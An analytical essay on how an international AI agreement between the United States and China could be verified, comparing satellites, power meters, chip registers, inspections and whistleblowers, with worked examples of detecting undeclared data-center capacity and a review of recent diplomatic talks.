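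### Four plans for an AI agreement

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by how much cooperation each one needs. A state can use five of them alone: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. Three require access to inspect data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two require new chips that report their location or any forbidden use. Wasil and colleagues call the five unilateral methods "national technical means", a much looser use of the term than in 1972, since whistleblowers are not a technical method.

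They regard satellites as a starting point and list ways to evade them, such as pumping a site's heat into a large body of water. An owner could hide from energy monitoring by putting the computers inside a power plant. They are more hopeful about infrared images, because they think the heat from chips is hard to mask. That seems too optimistic, since most of a data center's heat leaves in air or water vapor that thermal satellites barely detect.

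*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* first proposes that inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology. To prevent training, the paper also suggests limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. The chips in a group of, say, 128 could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check the link without seeing any code.

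*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models were made as claimed, that they have the required properties, that known data centers aren't doing undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist. Satellites help mainly with the last task. A cheater will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so perfect meters at declared sites achieve little if a secret site is easy to build.

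For declared sites, the report proposes security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. A trusted computer could also repeat a sample of the declared work to check whether the results match. Many of these devices don't exist yet, and the report predicts that cheaters will find ways around the technical methods until those methods improve substantially.

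Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a complete treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would limit training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strictest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

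| | Satellites | Chip records | Meters and sensors | Inspectors | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A starting point for finding large sites | Chips that report their location | Grid data, mainly for large violations | Visit data centers, chip factories and developers | Rewards and legal protection |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Secondary | The main tool, starting at the factory | Power readings alone are weak evidence of what chips are doing | Count chips, install cameras | Useful for many kinds of rules |
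| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | A supplement | Track production and location | Sensors attached to the chips | Visit sites, interview staff | One of six main layers |
| Scher and colleagues | Find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Every group above 16 H100-equivalents | Continuous, on site | Monitor declared sites, visit suspected ones | Protection and asylum |

#### Gaps in the draft treaty

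The draft treaty's registration threshold is more than 600 times smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites work well. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding sites of that size, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. Below 10,000, the treaty depends on sales records, inspectors and informants.

Its timetable also assumes a lot of cooperation. Authorities would find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, every site above 1,000 by the tenth day and every site above 100 by the hundredth. The rest would take two years. A government that wanted to comply might come close, since it could demand records from every chip dealer, but a government that wanted to cheat would be in charge of searching for the chips it had hidden.

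Surprise visits are supposed to deal with that. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials from another member could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But each visit would need the unanimous approval of the treaty's executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it, but no member has ever requested one.

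The draft also caps these visits at 20 a year in each country. If a satellite search left 110 suspicious buildings in one country, ten of them actually data centers, inspectors would need five and a half years to visit them all.

Another weakness is in the promise not to interfere with national technical means. The draft copies it from 1972 but defines those means to include "cyber" capabilities. Read literally, the promise might require a company to leave a foreign intelligence service's spyware in place if the service was using it to check compliance. The draft does require each country to act within international law, but governments disagree about how that law applies to hacking. Governments would find it easier to sign a promise limited to satellites.

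Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips the inspectors missed would age without being replaced. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check that each other's authorities were tracking chips honestly.

### A 500 MW site with 150 MW too much

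Suppose an agreement allows a site 500 MW of IT power and the owner declares that amount. If satellite estimates can be off by up to a factor of 1.4, any estimate from about 357 to 700 MW is consistent with the declaration. If the owner has installed another 150 MW without declaring it, even a perfectly accurate estimate of 650 MW would fall within that range.

If the errors are lognormal, a government that objects only to estimates above 700 MW would miss this violation 61 percent of the time. If each H100-equivalent uses as much power as at Colossus 2, the extra 150 MW could run about 176,000 of them, more than twice as many as Horinger has.

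Satellite images are more likely to reveal the extra 150 MW if the owner adds it later. Suppose the site began with 200 identical chillers, each supporting 2.5 MW of IT power. Another 150 MW would need 60 more chillers, and an analyst comparing images from before and after would be very unlikely to miss them. An error in the estimated capacity of each chiller would change both totals by the same proportion, so the analyst would still know that cooling capacity had risen by 30 percent. The extra 150 MW is most likely to go unnoticed if it was there from the beginning, if the owner had spare cooling, or if the new cooling equipment is out of sight.

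#### What a meter would catch

A meter on the site's electricity supply narrows the gap. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 500 MW of computers should never draw more than 700 MW in total, while one with 650 MW would draw 910 MW at full load. A meter accurate to 1 percent could easily show the difference. It would have to cover on-site turbines as well as the grid connection.

The owner could still cheat by running the computers below full capacity. At 70 percent of capacity, 650 MW of computers use only 455 MW, which would look normal for the declared site. The meter therefore stops the owner from running all the computers at full capacity without being detected, but it can't rule out extra computers.

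The owner could also lie about the cooling. If the true PUE were 1.2, a reading of 700 MW would allow for 583 MW of IT power, 83 MW more than declared. Inspectors could prevent this by putting meters on the cables that supply the computer rooms.

#### What a visit would catch

Inspectors who can walk through the building can count the racks instead of estimating power from the cooling equipment. If each rack uses 130 kilowatts, as at Abilene, a 500 MW data center has about 3,850 racks and a 650 MW one has 5,000, which inspectors could count in a day or two.

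Inspectors might not have to count every rack. If the building held 5,000 racks and the register listed only 3,850, 23 percent would be unlisted. If inspectors picked 20 racks at random and checked their serial numbers against the register, the chance that all 20 would be listed is about 0.5 percent. They would need access to every room, though, or the owner could keep the unlisted racks behind a locked door. A satellite image of the roof would help them notice if the tour left out part of the building.

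A visit also lets inspectors confirm which chips are inside. A wrong guess about the chips can distort an estimate of computing capacity far more than overlooking 150 MW would.

What inspectors learn can go out of date after they leave, so an agreement also needs a way to watch the building between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Satellites can also help between visits. Their images are much more informative once inspectors have matched the chillers to a known amount of computing, because analysts no longer have to guess what each chiller supports.

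### An open race

If the United States and China race without an agreement that limits them, each still wants to know how much computing capacity the other has, how fast it is growing and whether something dangerous is about to happen. Satellites provide much of this information. An error of a factor of 1.4 at one site seldom matters when the aim is to tell whether a rival is building 1 GW or 10 GW a year.

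Only the developers can report how good their models are or how much of their research AI is doing, and in a race they have reasons to exaggerate, understate or keep quiet. Investors and outside evaluators have obtained some information from American companies, as with SpaceX's chip counts and METR's work at Anthropic. A rival government can read the published information but can't ask follow-up questions.

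The most useful reports in a race are probably warnings that prevent a mistake. If a large data center suddenly shut down, its owner's government might suspect sabotage when the cause was a fire. A quick denial from the rival wouldn't prove anything, but it could allow time for an investigation. Scher and colleagues suggest annual confidential exchanges of data center locations and capacities, and notice of very large training runs, as an early step toward their proposed treaty.

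### A pause

Satellites are best suited to monitoring a pause on new construction, because the work is slow enough for them to detect and any large new site would be suspicious. The 1972 freeze on missile silos is a close precedent.

The countries would still have to agree on what had already been built or started. In June 2026, three of the twelve buildings at Amazon's Madison site were only a faint outline on the ground. Amazon would say it had started them, but a Chinese official looking at the image might disagree. On the day the pause began, each side would need to declare every unfinished building, with its location and stage of construction. The other side could check most of that list by satellite.

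Work inside finished buildings is harder to freeze. After 1972, the Soviet Union replaced many single-warhead missiles in its existing silos with larger ones that carried up to six warheads. The freeze applied to the number of launchers, which didn't change. A company could likewise fill an empty hall with computers, or replace old chips with faster ones, without clearing any land. Stopping that would require reports of chip deliveries and inspectors to check them. The same reports would help detect new sites too small for satellites to pick out.

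Satellites could check a complete shutdown of a large site fairly well, but not a pause on training alone. Companies would presumably keep serving customers on the same chips, so the fans would keep running and the buildings would stay warm. To make a training pause checkable, the owner has to accept a suitable meter on the site's power supply or devices closer to the chips. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues would have the owner turn off chips when inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing.

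### A treaty with limits

A treaty that caps training or computing capacity requires the most cooperation from the country being monitored, because its rival has to know what every declared site contains, what the chips there are doing, and whether undeclared sites exist. Satellites can check the location and approximate size of large declared sites. They can also search for large undeclared sites, but they can't reliably find hidden ones. The rest of the information has to come from registers, monitoring devices, inspectors and informants.

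A hidden site matters less under a cap on a country's total capacity than under a low limit on training runs. If the cap were several million H100-equivalents, a hidden site of 10,000 would hardly affect the total, though it could quickly exceed the draft treaty's training limit.

Military data centers are an obvious place to cheat. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and rely more on automated devices there. Some such exception is probably unavoidable, since neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese army would give the other free access to its data centers. But those devices are the least tested part of the plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities for this reason. Satellites could help enforce that, at least for large sites, because a new row of cooling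 towers on a military base would be visible.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the two governments have barely reached the subject of verification. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.)

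Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this promise.

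Public accounts of what has been agreed so far mention no provision for verification. An incident channel doesn't need any, because a government can judge each message as it arrives. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be almost impossible to check from outside, because satellite images can't show whether an officer makes the choices or only approves a machine's.

The talks cover parts of the first two stages that Scher and colleagues imagine, which start with a joint declaration by the two leaders and move on to secure communication between officials. The second stage also includes confidential exchanges of data center locations and capacities, but Washington and Beijing haven't announced any. Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on strategic weapons nine years after they set up their hotline in 1963, and there may be less time to agree on limits for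 AI.

A promise by the United States and China not to blind each other's satellites or hide large data centers would be a modest next step, because neither country would have to admit inspectors or reveal its chip count. American sites are already easy to study, so the United States has more to gain from the promise, and Beijing might hesitate to make it.

### Whether good satellites make reports pointless

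Good satellites can weaken the case for declaring anything that is visible from outside. If a rival can already see a 500 MW site, it learns little from a declaration and may not offer much in return.

Satellite images also make states less reluctant to declare their sites. Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist monitoring because of what it would reveal, and a state reveals very little by confirming the location of a building that its rival has already photographed. The Soviet Union provided official counts of its missiles only after American satellites had been counting them for years.

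Washington would learn more from an equal exchange of reports than Beijing would, so China would probably want something else in return, perhaps better access to American chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might not need such broad export bans. Chinese companies could then buy more chips if they accepted monitoring.

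Satellites also make false declarations riskier. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check countries' declarations and plan its inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. Suppose a country declares 500 MW at each of five sites but has 650 MW at each. A rival that flags only estimates above 700 MW would have a 39 percent chance of flagging any given site. If the errors in its estimates were independent across sites, it would flag at least one of the five more than 90 percent of the time.

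Even if all five declarations were honest, each site would have a 10 percent chance of being flagged, so there would be about a 41 percent chance that the rival would wrongly suspect at least one. A government that could only watch from space would have no good way to tell an honest country with one bad estimate from a dishonest one that had been careful. If it could send inspectors to the flagged site, they could count the racks and clear the honest country within days.
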